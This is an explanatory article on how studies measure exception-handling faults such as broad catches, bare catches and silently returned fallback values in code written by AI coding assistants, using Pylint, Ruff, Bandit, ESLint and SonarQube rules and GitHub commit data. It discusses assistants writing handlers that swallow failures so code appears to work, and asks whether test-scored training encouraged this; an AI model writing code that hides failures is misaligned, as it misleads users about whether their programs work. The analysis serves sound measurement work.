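# Exception Handling in Code Written by Language Models: What the Studies Measure and Find

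## What exceptions are and what counts as handling them badly

Exception handling is the part of a program that deals with failed operations, such as opening a file that does not exist, sending data over a network connection that drops, or reading a word where the program needs a number. In Python, Java, C# and many other languages, a failed operation raises an *exception*, a signal that stops normal execution and passes up through the program until a piece of code called a *handler* catches it. Whoever writes the program has to choose where the handlers go, which failures each one catches and what happens afterwards. Language models, the AI systems behind coding assistants, now write this code too, and researchers have begun to count how often they do it badly.

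Exceptions are ordinary in working software. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) covers the test suites of 25 Python systems, which ran 5,372 methods (named pieces of code) and raised 1.4 million exceptions. About 21% of the methods raised at least one. Most of those did so rarely, which is part of the problem, because a handler can sit in a program for years before anything triggers it.

### How an exception travels

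Suppose a shop's program has a function that prints an invoice. It calls a function that adds up the order, which calls another that reads a single price from a file. If the file is missing, Python raises an exception inside the price function. If that function has no suitable handler, Python abandons the rest of it and passes the exception to the function that adds up the order, at the line that called the price function. If the exception isn't caught there, it passes to the invoice function. If no function catches it, the program stops and prints an error message with the chain of calls that led to the failure.

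To catch an exception, a programmer puts the lines that might fail in a `try` block and the handler in an `except` block beneath it (Java, C# and JavaScript call this a `catch` block). According to *Errors and Exceptions* in the Python documentation, Python runs the `try` block and skips the handler if no exception occurs. If a line raises an exception, Python skips the rest of the block and checks whether the exception's type matches the one named in the handler. If it does, the handler runs and the program continues after it. Otherwise, the exception passes to any outer `try` statement.

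Exception types form a hierarchy, and a handler for one type also catches all its subtypes. According to the Python documentation's *Built-in Exceptions*, `FileNotFoundError` is a kind of `OSError`, the type for operating system failures. `OSError` is a kind of `Exception`, which covers nearly everything that can go wrong in a running program. Python's designers deliberately left a few signals outside `Exception`, including `KeyboardInterrupt`, which Python raises when the user presses Control-C to stop the program.

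Some of a programmer's typos also belong to this tree. A missing bracket is a syntax error, and Python rejects the file before running any of it. But a misspelled name raises a `NameError`, which is a kind of `Exception`, only when Python reaches that line. So a handler that catches `Exception` to deal with missing files can also catch a spelling mistake.

### One function in four versions

Here is the price function with no handler at all:

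```python
def read_price(path):
    with open(path) as file:
        return float(file.read())
```

It opens the file, turns the text into a number and returns that number to its caller, the code that asked for the price. The word `with` makes sure that the file closes again whatever happens. The next version has a narrow handler, which catches a missing file and nothing else. It attaches a hint to the exception and raises it again:

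```python
def read_price(path):
    try:
        with open(path) as file:
            return float(file.read())
    except FileNotFoundError as err:
        err.add_note("Has the nightly price import run?")
        raise
```

A broad catch looks much the same. This one replaces the last three lines, writes a message to the program's log and returns zero:

```python
    except Exception as err:
        logging.error("Could not read price: %s", err)
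        return 0
```

The last version names no exception type, and its handler consists of `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing:

```python
    except:
        pass
```

Now suppose that the file is missing or, separately, that the file is there but the programmer typed `flaot` for `float`. The caller receives the following:

| Version | File missing | `float` misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| No handler | `FileNotFoundError` | `NameError` |
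| Narrow handler | `FileNotFoundError`, with the hint | `NameError` |
| Broad catch that logs and returns 0 | the number 0 | the number 0 |
| Bare catch with `pass` | `None`, Python's empty value | `None` |

With no handler or a narrow one, the exception identifies the real problem and the caller can act on it. With the broad catch, an order for three packets of tea comes to zero and the invoice goes out. The log contains a line about `flaot`, but someone has to open the log to see it. The bare catch is uglier and leaves no record, but in this case it arguably does less damage than the version that logs, because Python cannot multiply three by `None` and the program will probably stop. The resulting error would point to the invoice arithmetic rather than the file.

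*Idioms and Anti-Idioms in Python*, Zadka's older companion to the official tutorial, has a similar slip, `opne` for `open`, in a `try` block with a bare `except` that prints "could not open file!" and quits. Misled by the message, the programmer inspects a file that has nothing wrong with it. Ubuntu's *Handling exceptions*, a coding guide, forbids catching `NameError` at all.

### The faults that studies count

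A *broad catch* is a handler for a very general exception type, such as Python's `Exception`. It also catches failures that its author did not foresee. The harm tends to increase as the program grows. MITRE's *CWE-396*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes how the old handler catches new types of exception raised by code added later, without anyone considering the new failures. MITRE lists the pattern as a security weakness partly because a generic exception can hide the traces of an attack.

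A *bare catch* names no exception type. It is the broadest kind of catch because it catches even the signals that Python keeps outside `Exception`. The OpenSSF guide to secure Python shows a loop whose bare catch absorbs Control-C, so the user has to kill the process from outside. In *PEP 760*, Galindo Salgado and Cannon (2024) proposed removing the bare form from Python. They argued that a reader cannot tell whether the programmer wanted to catch those signals or forgot about them, and that Python has an explicit way to write either intention. They withdrew the proposal, and the bare catch remains legal.

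A *swallowed exception* is one that a handler catches and neither re-raises nor reports to the caller, so the program continues as if nothing had failed. Whether a handler swallows exceptions doesn't depend on how broad it is. A broad catch that re-raises the exception swallows nothing, while a handler for `FileNotFoundError` alone that contains only `pass` swallows every missing-file error. MITRE's own example of good code has three narrow handlers, each of which only writes a line to the log. A study counting swallowed exceptions could include all three, even though none is a broad catch.

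Opinions differ on whether logging is enough. Pylint's *bare-except / W0702*, which explains a rule in a static analyser (a tool that flags patterns in source code without running it), accepts a bare catch that logs the full trace, because the user then at least knows that an error occurred. But calling code does not normally check the log, so the function that adds up the order treats a returned zero the same way whether or not the error was logged.

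That zero is a *fallback value*, a default such as zero or an empty list that a function returns when it cannot compute a result. Some fallback values are legitimate. Pylint's example of correct code catches a failed import and sets the missing module to `None`, which later code can check for. A fallback value is a fault when the caller cannot tell it from a real result. Zero could be a real price, and an empty list is the correct result of a search that found nothing. *Defensive coding* is the habit of wrapping operations in handlers that return fallback values instead of letting the program fail at once. It produces programs that rarely crash but are sometimes wrong without anyone noticing.

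The remaining fault is a *missing error path*, a foreseeable failure for which the code has no check, handler or clean-up. The price function has some of these. For example, it doesn't check for negative numbers, so one in the file raises no exception and goes onto the invoice. If the programmer had opened the file without `with`, the function would also have lacked clean-up, and a failure while converting the text could have left the file open.

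The version with no handler is not necessarily faulty, though. Zadka works through several ways of reading a line from a file and recommends one with no handler, because the caller can deal with the exception or let it rise further. Whether an error path is missing depends on the code further up the call chain, so this fault is much harder to detect than a broad catch.

Most of these patterns are *code smells*: they make a program harder to maintain or debug without necessarily making it wrong.

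### When a broad catch is right

Some code has to survive failures that nobody can list in advance. The standard case is the outermost loop of a server, which takes requests from many users and should not go down because one request hit a bug:

```python
while True:
    request = next_request()
    try:
        reply = answer(request)
    except Exception:
        logging.exception("Request failed")
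        reply = "500 Internal Server Error"
    send(reply)
```

The handler is as broad as the one in the price function, but it records the full trace, and the user who sent the request receives an error rather than an invented answer. It also sits at the top of the program, where no caller remains that could handle the exception better. Zadka allows a catch-all in a program's main function for much the same reason, and also allows catching `Exception` in a framework that runs other people's code. The Python documentation describes a related case, in which a loop runs a series of tests, collects any exceptions they raise, and raises them together at the end.

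Clean-up is the other main justification. Galindo Salgado and Cannon cite code from the mailing-list software Mailman that opens a database transaction, cancels it if anything goes wrong, and then raises the exception again. The OpenSSF guide even allows a program to swallow an exception while closing a file or network connection, provided that the failure does not affect what the program does next.

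Whether `except Exception` counts as bad handling depends on where the handler sits and what it does with the exception. A study that counts only the words will include server loops that use them soundly along with price functions that use them badly.

### How often human programmers do it

None of this began with language models. de Pádua and Shang (2017), in *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns*, searched 16 open-source projects, seven in C# and nine in Java, for 19 practices that earlier writers had condemned. The projects included Hadoop, Elasticsearch and the Spring Framework, and contained 11,797 handlers, 9,446 of them in the Java code. The researchers' tool parsed the source code and also traced which exceptions could reach each handler. All 19 anti-patterns turned up. Only five of them affected more than a fifth of the handlers in the median project:

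| Anti-pattern | Meaning | Median share of handlers |
|---|---|---|
| Unhandled exceptions | The handler does not catch every exception that the `try` block can raise | 40.8% |
| Generic catch | The handler names a general type such as `Exception` | 31.9% |
| Unreachable handler | No exception that the handler could catch can occur | 28.0% |
| Over-catch | One handler catches several different, more specific exceptions | 24.6% |
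| Destructive wrapping | The handler replaces the exception with a new one | 22.3% |

The swallowing patterns were less common. Based on de Pádua and Shang's project figures, the handler in the median project was empty in about 9% of cases, only logged or displayed a message in about 10%, and returned null (the Java and C# counterpart of `None`) in about 7%.

The most common anti-pattern is often hardly a fault, because a handler higher up may be better placed to deal with an exception that the first one lets through. The narrow version of the price function would count as an example, since it does not catch the error that Python raises when the file contains a word instead of a number. The surest way to avoid this anti-pattern is to catch everything, but that counts as another one, the generic catch. De Pádua and Shang note this trade-off themselves, observing that generic handlers leave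 fewer exceptions unhandled. Their list even includes logging an exception and then raising it again, which the Python tutorial describes as the most common way to handle `Exception`. With a list this broad, it is not surprising that every project contained at least one anti-pattern.

In the median C# project, about three quarters of the handlers were generic, compared with 17.6% in the median Java project, and even the lowest C# rate was above the highest Java rate. De Pádua and Shang suggest that differences between the languages explain this. Java's compiler requires programmers to either handle or declare certain exceptions, and Java editing tools propose the specific type to catch, whereas C# has no such requirement. Python doesn't either, so the C# rate may be a better guide to Python code, though the study didn't include any. Rates also varied widely between projects in the same language.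 Among the Java projects, empty handlers made up 2.6% of all handlers in Hadoop YARN and 31% in the core of the Eclipse development tools. Whether AI-written code looks better or worse than human code can therefore depend on which human code the researchers choose.

Rare patterns can still cause serious failures. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 failures of five widely used distributed systems, 48 of them catastrophic. It traced 92% of the catastrophic failures to incorrect handling of non-fatal errors that the software had correctly signalled. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the code had ignored the error or only logged it.

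This leaves three questions about code written by language models. How common are these faults, and are they more common than in comparable human code? How much do they vary between models? And did reinforcement learning on coding tasks make them more frequent, as many programmers believe? This form of training scores a model's programs automatically, usually by running tests on them.

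## How researchers detect and count bad handling

Researchers usually detect bad handling with a static analyser, because it can check hundreds of thousands of code changes, too many for a person to review. Each analyser applies fixed rules, and small differences between analysers' rules can change a study's result. Researchers also have to choose what to divide the count by and determine which code an AI wrote.

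### From source code to a warning

Pylint's *How to Write a Checker* distinguishes checks that read a file as raw text, checks that read it as a list of tokens (the separate words and symbols of the code), and checks that work on a syntax tree. The exception rules work on the tree, which represents a program by its structure rather than its spelling. Slightly simplified, the tree for the price function with the broad catch looks like this:

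```
function read_price
└─ try
   ├─ body: open the file, return the number
   └─ handler
      ├─ type: Exception
      ├─ name: err
      └─ body
         ├─ call logging.error
         └─ return 0
```

Pylint builds this tree with a library called Astroid. Each `try` node in the tree holds a list of its handlers. Pylint walks the tree from the top, following each branch to its end before starting the next, and runs the relevant checks as it enters each node. At a `try` node, the exception check examines each handler's exception type and body in turn.

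Searching the syntax tree avoids the false matches of a plain text search for `except Exception`, which would also find those words in comments and error messages. Pylint also works out what a name refers to, so it gives a handler for `Problem` the same warning as one for `Exception` if an earlier line contains `Problem = Exception`.

But the check covers only the handler, not what the caller does with a returned zero or whether the `try` statement is in the outermost loop of a server.

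### Pylint's rules for bare and broad catches

Pylint's source code from shortly before version 3.0 gives the exact conditions for two warnings. Pylint issues W0702, *bare-except*, if a handler names no exception type and has no `raise` statement directly in its body. It issues W0718, *broad-exception-caught*, if a handler with no `raise` directly in its body catches `Exception` or `BaseException` (the parent type that also covers Control-C), alone or in a list with other types. Users can change which types count as too broad.

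Pylint's *broad-exception-caught / W0718*, the public explanation of the rule, does not mention the exemption for handlers that raise. The word "directly" matters too. These two handlers do exactly the same thing:

```python
except Exception:
    if debug:
        raise
    return 0
```

```python
except Exception:
    if not debug:
        return 0
    raise
```

Both handlers re-raise the exception when `debug` is set and otherwise return zero. Pylint flags the one that begins with `if debug` because its `raise` is nested inside the `if`. It doesn't flag the other, which swallows just as many exceptions.

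Any `raise` exempts a handler from these checks, even one that replaces the original exception with a new one, which de Pádua and Shang counted as destructive wrapping. Logging does not exempt a handler, so W0702 flags a bare catch that logs the full trace, even though this is acceptable under the advice published with that check. For the same reason, W0718 flags the sound broad catch in the server loop.

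The rule also misses a lot. It passes a handler for `OSError`, and one that lists eight specific types that together cover almost anything the code could raise. It also passes `with suppress(Exception):`, a standard Python shorthand for swallowing exceptions, because the code contains no `try` statement and the check never runs.

Pylint used to call the broad-catch rule W0703, so researchers comparing counts over time will find nothing if they search older results for W0718. Also, the message for W0702, the bare-catch rule, advises programmers who want to catch every program error to write `except Exception:`, which triggers W0718. If a newer model writes fewer bare catches than an older one, it may be writing `except Exception:` instead, and researchers would have to add the two counts to see this.

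### Empty handlers and logged exceptions

Ruff, a Python analyser from Astral, divides the checks differently. Its *bare-except (E722)* rule covers handlers that name no exception type, and its *blind-except (BLE001)* rule covers handlers for `Exception` and `BaseException`. BLE001 exempts handlers that re-raise the exception or log the full trace, either with `logging.exception` or with `logging.error` or `logging.critical` and the option that adds the trace.

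Ruff and Pylint differ in how they treat a handler that logs an exception and swallows it. The price function's broad catch calls plain `logging.error`, which records the message without the trace, so both tools flag it. If the programmer changes `logging.error` to `logging.exception`, Ruff's warning disappears and Pylint's remains, although the caller still receives a price of zero. Under the definition of a swallowed exception used here, Pylint's result is better for the price function and Ruff's is better for the server loop, but neither tool can distinguish the two cases.

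A separate rule, OpenStack's *B110*, flags a `try` statement whose handler contains only `pass`. It comes from Bandit, a security analyser for Python that began in the cloud-software project OpenStack. The reason given is partly security, as in MITRE's entry on generic catches. Ruff has its own copy of the rule, Astral's *try-except-pass (S110)*, which recommends replacing `pass` with a call to `logging.exception`. The corrected code keeps `except Exception`, so Pylint would flag it.

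By default, both OpenStack's and Astral's versions of the rule apply only to handlers that catch a general exception type or name no type. A handler that catches `FileNotFoundError` and does nothing passes unless the user turns on an option. Code can also easily escape the rule by accident. *try_except_pass.py*, a copy of Bandit's test cases in the Linux distribution Debian, contains a bare catch that discards any exception and sets a variable to 2 as a fallback, with the comment "good". Another test case has `pass` followed by the same assignment, with the comment "silly, but ok".

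What Ruff counts depends on its configuration and version. By default, it applies only a small set of rules, which includes the one for bare catches but neither BLE001 nor S110, so a researcher who runs it unconfigured counts bare catches and misses every `except Exception`. According to Ruff's *Change BLE001 to correctly parse exception tuples*, BLE001 used to miss `Exception` when it was listed with other types, as in `except (ValueError, Exception)`. Two studies that report "BLE001 warnings" may therefore have counted different things if they used different versions of Ruff.

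### Why JavaScript has no broad-catch rule

A JavaScript `catch` clause can't specify an exception type, so every handler catches everything, and a rule against broad catches would have to flag all of them. The word after `catch` is only a variable that holds the exception, and MDN, the standard reference for web programming, describes it as optional. In the version of the syntax tree documented by Deno, a JavaScript runtime, a catch clause has a variable and a body but no field for a type. MITRE's entry on generic catches lists C++, Java, C# and Python as affected languages, but not JavaScript.

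To handle one kind of failure, a JavaScript programmer has to catch every exception, test it inside the catch block and rethrow it if it is of another kind. An analyser could look for that test, but it would need a much more complex rule than Pylint's. A combined total of broad catches in Python and JavaScript code therefore measures, in effect, only the Python code.

The nearest JavaScript equivalent is ESLint's *no-empty* rule, which flags empty `catch` blocks along with empty `if` statements and loops, so a researcher has to pick out the `catch` blocks from the results. A comment inside the block satisfies the rule, and ESLint's own example of correct code is a handler containing only the comment "continue regardless of error". In Python, a comment next to `pass` makes no difference, because comments are not part of the syntax tree. The JavaScript rule could therefore make a model that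 comments its code heavily look better than one that swallows just as many exceptions without comments. The rule also has an option that permits all empty `catch` blocks.

### SonarQube's rules for Java

SonarQube, made by SonarSource, checks the surrounding code before it flags a broad catch. SonarSource's *Java static code analysis* lists 28 rules on error handling, and the main one for broad catches (S2221) flags a handler for `Exception` only if no method called in the `try` block explicitly throws `Exception`. The rule allows for such methods because their callers have little choice but to catch `Exception`. To apply it, SonarQube has to look up the declarations of the called methods, which Pylint never does. But if a method is carelessly declared to throw `Exception`, the rule won't flag the broad catches around any call to it.

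This rule applies whether or not the handler logs the exception. SonarSource's example of bad code has a comment about logging the exception, and MITRE's has an actual logging call. One of SonarSource's suggested corrections catches two specific types plus `RuntimeException`, which covers most programming mistakes in Java, including the use of a null reference. That handler is nearly as broad as the one it replaces but still passes, although the programmer has at least had to make the intention explicit. A separate rule covers `Throwable` and `Error`, which include failures of the Java system itself.

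### The four price functions under the rules

The table shows what each rule does with the four versions of the price function. The ESLint and SonarQube entries apply to a direct translation into JavaScript or Java. Java has no bare catch, so its entry in the last column is for an empty `Exception` handler.

| Rule | No handler | Narrow handler | Broad catch that logs and returns 0 | Bare catch with `pass` |
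|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pylint W0702 | no warning | no warning | no warning | warning |
| Pylint W0718 | no warning | no warning | warning | no warning |
| Ruff E722 and BLE001 together | no warning | no warning | warning, unless it logs the trace | warning |
| Bandit B110 or Ruff S110 | no warning | no warning | no warning | warning |
| ESLint `no-empty` | no warning | no warning | no warning | warning, unless it contains a comment |
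| SonarQube S2221 | no warning | no warning | warning | warning |

The rules for empty handlers catch the version with `pass` but all miss the one that returns zero, which arguably does more damage.

The column for the version without a handler is blank because each of these rules starts from a `try` statement. That's a fair result for the price function on its own. But the rules would also flag nothing in a complete invoicing program in which no function deals with a missing file, so a model that never wrote a handler would get a perfect score.

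More advanced tools, such as de Pádua and Shang's exception tracer, can do better, and so can Java's compiler. MITRE points out that a broad catch disables the compiler's help, because the compiler no longer reports an error when someone adds a new type of exception.

### Dividing the count by something

A raw count of warnings means little until researchers divide it by some measure of how much code there was, and the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose two models solve the same task. Model A writes 1,000 lines with 10 handlers, 4 of them broad, and Model B writes 400 lines with 5 handlers, 3 of them broad. Model A has more broad handlers per task, but Model B has more per 1,000 lines (7.5 versus 4).

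| Measure | Model A | Model B | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad catches per task | 4 | 3 | A |
| Broad catches per 1,000 lines | 4.0 | 7.5 | B |
| Share of handlers that are broad | 40% | 60% | B |

All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. The count per task matters to someone who has to review and maintain the code, and A leaves that person more to fix. The share of handlers comes closest to measuring habit, or how often the model catches too much when it catches anything. The rate per thousand lines is the easiest to calculate but probably the hardest to interpret, because it depends on how verbose the rest of the code is. If B's program had 600 more lines of comments and blank space, its rate would fall to 3.0, below A's, even though its handlers would be the same.

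The share of handlers has a similar weakness. If B added five unnecessary narrow handlers, its share would drop from 60% to 30%. If a model writes no handlers, the share is undefined and the other two measures are both zero. Those zeros look like excellent results, but the model may have left out handlers the code needed.

Studies of real projects often use commits, the recorded changes that make up a project's history, as the denominator. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports both the average number of issues per commit and the share of commits with at least one issue. A commit can be a one-line correction or an entire new program, so a coding assistant used for large jobs will look worse on both measures than one used for small repairs. The paper also reports each rule's share of all the issues found. This shows which problems are most common, but it can't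 be used to rank models on exception handling, because a model's share of broad catches rises if it leaves fewer unused variables.

### Human readers, model judges and injected faults

A person reading the code can take the context into account and judge the server loop correctly, but this takes time, and readers disagree. Researchers therefore have two people label the same sample independently and report how far they agree beyond chance, usually as Cohen's kappa. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). Two of the researchers on Liu and colleagues' study judged whether 99 of the analysers' warnings pointed to real issues. They agreed on 95 (96%), for a kappa of 0.85. The chance agreement works out to about 73%, because both readers judged most of the warnings to be real, so the 96% alone would have made the task look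 easier than it was.

After the two had settled their differences, they counted 85.9% of the warnings as real. Liu and colleagues also report a recall of 100%, meaning that the pipeline missed nothing, but their sample contained only items that an analyser had flagged, so it could not have included a missed fault. The sample also provides little evidence about exception handling. Going by the share of broad catches among all the issues, only eight or nine of the 99 items would have been broad catches, too few to estimate how often that rule is wrong.

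Researchers can also have a language model label the code, by giving it the code and a written description of the fault. This costs much less than human reading, and unlike a fixed rule, a model can take a handler's purpose into account. But its labels can change with the wording of the request or from one run to the next, and models used as judges tend to favour long, elaborate answers and text resembling their own. In exception handling, both tendencies may lead a model to rate code with excessive handlers as careful work. A confident comment above an empty handler may also lead it to miss the fault. Researchers need to check the model's labels against human labels, ideally for code it labelled clean as well as code it labelled faulty.

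The most direct instrument is to make something fail and see what the program does. In fault injection, a tester replaces an operation with one that fails on purpose. In Python, a few lines are enough to simulate a file that the program has no permission to open:

```python
from unittest.mock import patch

with patch("builtins.open", side_effect=PermissionError):
    result = read_price("tea.txt")
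```

With no handler or the narrow one, the `PermissionError` reaches the caller. The broad catch sets `result` to 0, and the bare catch sets it to `None`. The test records what the caller receives, so researchers don't have to decide whether logging counts as handling. The same method can also expose a missing error path when run on the whole invoicing program, which none of the rules above can do.

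Fault injection requires code that runs, though, which rules out most fragments and many old commits whose supporting libraries have changed. It tests only the failures that someone thought to inject, and only if the program reaches the affected line. The tester also has to decide what the correct response is, and counting every crash as a failure rewards defensive code that returns a price of zero instead of crashing.

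### Finding out what an AI wrote

In controlled generation, researchers give every model the same tasks and save the output. They therefore know which model wrote each sample, and the shared tasks make this the best method for comparing models. However, the method is less realistic than ordinary programming because the tasks are often short and self-contained, with no older code to imitate and nobody editing the result before using it. Exception handlers matter most where a program uses files, networks or other people's code, and a small exercise may do little of this.

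Studies of real projects have to infer who wrote the code. Some look only for signs that a project uses an AI tool, such as a configuration file for the coding assistant Cursor. Liu and colleagues object that such a file suggests someone used the tool but doesn't identify which changes came from it. They instead search each commit's metadata for an AI agent's login name, author name or email address, or for a line that credits the tool as co-author. They then run the analysers on each affected file as it stood just before and just after the commit. An issue counts as introduced by the AI if it is on a line that the commit changed and the earlier version has no issue with the same rule and message at about the same line.

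This before-and-after comparison avoids attributing old code in the same file to the AI. It can still misattribute code that an assistant moves. If the assistant moves a function with a broad catch from one file to another, the handler counts as introduced because it is new to the second file and on a changed line, even though a human may have written it years ago.

The larger weakness is that commit metadata doesn't reliably show who wrote the code. A programmer who copies code out of a chat window leaves no record there, and a commit with an AI co-author may contain plenty of human work. Liu and colleagues checked 100 of their commits by hand and confirmed all 99 that were still available, but they relied on the metadata and commit messages to do so. Their check confirms that the search rules work as intended but cannot establish who wrote a particular handler. The labels also tend to name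 a product rather than a model. Liu and colleagues, for example, group all versions of Claude under one name.

Attribution by file labels a whole file as AI-written or human-written, typically based on who created it, a note in its header or the output of a classifier trained to recognise AI-written text. Files are convenient to study because each has a definite length and number of handlers, and researchers can pair an AI-written file with a human-written one of similar size and purpose. But a person may have rewritten half of the handlers since an assistant created the file, and classifiers also make mistakes. A classifier that relies on stylistic habits such as heavy commenting or frequent `try` blocks will select AI-written files partly by the exception handling that researchers want to measure.

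Finding human-written code for comparison is even harder. A missing AI label doesn't prove that a person wrote the code, so Liu and colleagues decided not to compare their commits with unlabelled ones. Code written before AI assistants existed is safely human, but any differences from it could also reflect other changes in programming habits since then.

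## Broad catches in AI-authored commits on GitHub

Liu and colleagues collected 302,579 AI-authored commits from 6,299 public GitHub projects. Broad exception handling was the most frequent fault in them, with 41,374 cases. It is less clear how much the assistants are to blame, because the study did not compare these commits with human-written code or count the handlers that were fine.

### What the analysers found

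The commits came from five coding assistants: GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. Every project had at least 100 GitHub stars, and every commit changed production code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Liu and colleagues left out commits that only deleted code. They compared the analysers' results before and after each commit and counted only new issues on changed lines.

They found 484,366 issues, of which 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% were correctness issues and 4.7% were security issues. These were the most frequent rules in Python:

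| Fault | Share of Python issues | Number of issues |
|---|---|---|
| Broad exception handling | 14.9% | 41,374 |
| Argument that the function never uses | 8.8% | 24,357 |
| Variable that is never defined | 8.6% | 23,856 |
| Outside use of a protected member | 7.1% | 19,796 |
| Import that the file never uses | 6.3% | 17,376 |

Broad exception handling makes up 8.5% of the issues across all three languages. That figure covers a lot of code that could never have triggered the rule, because JavaScript and TypeScript handlers cannot name an exception type.

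Undefined variables are also near the top of the list, which is unfortunate because a broad catch can hide the errors they cause. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for extracting text from websites, Devin wrote a call that used an undefined variable named `cache`. Python raises a `NameError` whenever it reaches that line, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix the bug. If the call had been inside a broad catch that returned a fallback value, the bug could have lasted much longer, as with the misspelled `float` in the price function. Liu and colleagues do not report how often undefined variables and broad catches occur together.

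### From a share of issues to a rate per commit

The analysers flagged 41,374 broad catches in 302,579 AI-authored commits, or about 14 per 100 commits. Only 25,740 commits (8.5%) introduced any code smell, so at least 91.5% added no flagged broad catch, and the commits that did add them averaged at least 1.6 each.

The rate for Python alone must be higher, because the 302,579 commits include some that changed only JavaScript or TypeScript. If half of the commits changed Python code, for example, the rate among those would be about 27 per 100.

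The 14.9% is a share of the issues that the analysers flagged in Python, not of all the handlers that the assistants wrote. Liu and colleagues did not count every handler, so the share that were too broad is unknown. If the assistants wrote 60,000 handlers, 69% were too broad, but if they wrote 400,000, only about 10% were, and the published counts are consistent with both totals. De Pádua and Shang found that 31.9% of handlers were generic in the median human project in Java and C#, so the assistants' share could be well above or well below that figure.

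The share also depends on which rules the researchers include. Simmons, Barnett and colleagues (2020), in *A large-scale comparative analysis of Coding Standard conformance*, ran Pylint with its default settings on human-written projects. In their 1,099 ordinary Python projects, messages about the names of variables and functions were on average 53 times as common as messages about broad catches. Rules about naming and long lines don't appear among the most frequent rules in the AI-authored commits, so Liu and colleagues almost certainly excluded them. Excluding them is sensible, because a badly named variable does little harm, but broad exception handling would probably not have ranked first if they had been included.

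### A bare catch in ArchiveBox

As an example of the fault, Liu and colleagues use a commit to ArchiveBox, a program that saves copies of web pages and has more than 27,000 stars. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had changed how the program loads its metadata, which it keeps in a file in the common JSON format:

```python
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
except:
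    pass
```

A handler for a missing or damaged file would have been reasonable, but this one names no exception type and does nothing. After any failure, `data` is unset or still has its previous value, and the program continues. The handler is both a bare catch and a swallowed exception. The study classifies it as broad exception handling, so that category apparently combines Pylint's separate rules for bare and broad catches.

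A commit titled "fix: address PR review comments from cubic-dev-ai" fixed the problem in ArchiveBox within hours. Going by the title, one AI tool seems to have reported a problem in code that another had written.

Some of the 41,374 cases are less serious than this one, and some are sound, like the broad catch in the server loop. If the 85.9% precision from the hand-checked sample applied to this rule, about 35,500 of the cases would be real issues, but the sample included too few broad catches to confirm that rate.

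### Issues removed and issues that survived

The assistants' commits removed 439,817 code smells and added 432,748, a net reduction of 7,069. This is evidence against the idea that assistants are steadily filling projects with code smells. However, Liu and colleagues do not break these totals down by rule, so broad catches could have increased even though code smells decreased overall.

A removed smell was not necessarily fixed, because a smell also disappears when an assistant deletes the function that contains it. Moving the function to another file would probably count as one smell removed and one added.

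Liu and colleagues then checked which of the new issues were still in the latest version of each project. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 22.7% remained. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old, 28.2% at three to six months, 19.4% at six to nine months and 22.8% for older issues, so it did not rise or fall steadily with age. Nearly four fifths of the newest issues were already gone, so most issues that disappear seem to do so early, perhaps while someone is still working on the new code.

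This figure is also an average over all rules, and broad catches may well last longer than most violations. An editor can delete an unused import automatically, but someone has to work out which failures can occur before narrowing a handler. The broad catch in ArchiveBox was fixed quickly, but it is only one case.

The overall share of issues still present may also be too low for a typical commit. The accuracy figures for the hand-checked sample imply that 48 of its 99 issues were still present, about twice the overall rate. A few very large commits might explain the gap. Commits with at least one issue had 17.5 on average, so a project that deletes one large AI-written file can remove hundreds of issues at once, all of which the study counts as resolved.

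Anyone could calculate the missing figures for broad catches from the data that Liu and colleagues have released. The data include the analysers' output for all 6,299 projects, about 17 gigabytes, with records of which issues survived. They also include the list of commits, so someone could fetch the code and count the handlers.

### The same rule in human-written Python

Simmons and colleagues measured broad catches in human-written projects from before language models wrote much code. They found an average of 1.3 per 1,000 non-blank lines in ordinary projects and 0.3 in 1,048 data science projects. They point out that data science code may simply handle fewer exceptions, so the lower rate does not necessarily mean that data scientists are more careful. The median project in both groups had no broad catches, so a minority of projects accounts for the averages.

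At the human average of 1.3 broad catches per 1,000 lines of Python, 41,374 broad catches would correspond to about 32 million lines. The AI-authored commits therefore had a higher rate than the human average if they added fewer than 32 million lines of Python, which is about 105 lines per commit across all 302,579 commits, including those without any Python.

The true number could be higher or lower than this. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that the median pull request, a proposed change made up of one or more commits, ranged from 61 changed lines for Devin to 495 for Claude Code. A single commit is often smaller than a pull request, but a few very large commits can raise the average far above the median. Without a line count, these studies can't show whether the assistants' rate was higher than the human rate.

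The comparison has other problems. The human rate leaves out bare catches, which Pylint counts under another rule, while the AI total seems to include them. Simmons and colleagues also gave every project equal weight regardless of size, whereas the AI total comes mostly from projects that used assistants heavily.

Comparing how the rules rank doesn't require a line count. In the ordinary human projects, unused variables were about 2.5 times as common as broad catches. In the AI-authored commits, unused variables were not among the top five rules for Python, so there were at most 17,376, and broad catches were at least 2.4 times as common as unused variables.

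A larger and more recent body of code shows a similar difference. In *Comparing ML-Specific and General Python Code Smells Across Project Characteristics*, Agh, Cimendag and Wagner (2026) ran Pylint on 279 machine learning projects with nearly 18 million lines of code. They downloaded the code in November 2025, so some of it may be AI-written, but every project had at least five years of history. Their list of the 20 most frequent rules, which excludes messages about style, imports and documentation, includes unused variables, unused arguments and access to protected members, but not broad catches. In the AI-authored commits, by contrast, broad catches outnumber unused arguments 1.7 to 1.

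Broad catches thus make up a larger share of the faults in AI-written Python than in these human projects. That fits the view that assistants catch too much, and I would expect a better comparison to show the same difference if assistants leave the usual number of unused variables and arguments. But they may leave fewer, in which case broad catches would rank higher among the faults without being more common. Comparing against machine learning code may also exaggerate the difference, since data science projects have a low rate of broad catches.

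### Other studies of code that assistants wrote

Kraishan shows that a reasonable comparison with human code is possible. The study compares pull requests from five coding agents with 4,027 human ones. The human pull requests come from the same seven months and from projects that also received agents' pull requests. Some of them probably contain AI-written code, the problem that deterred Liu and colleagues, but that should mostly make the two groups look more alike than they are. However, Kraishan searched the added lines for patterns such as security risks and over-long lines, and included no rule on exceptions.

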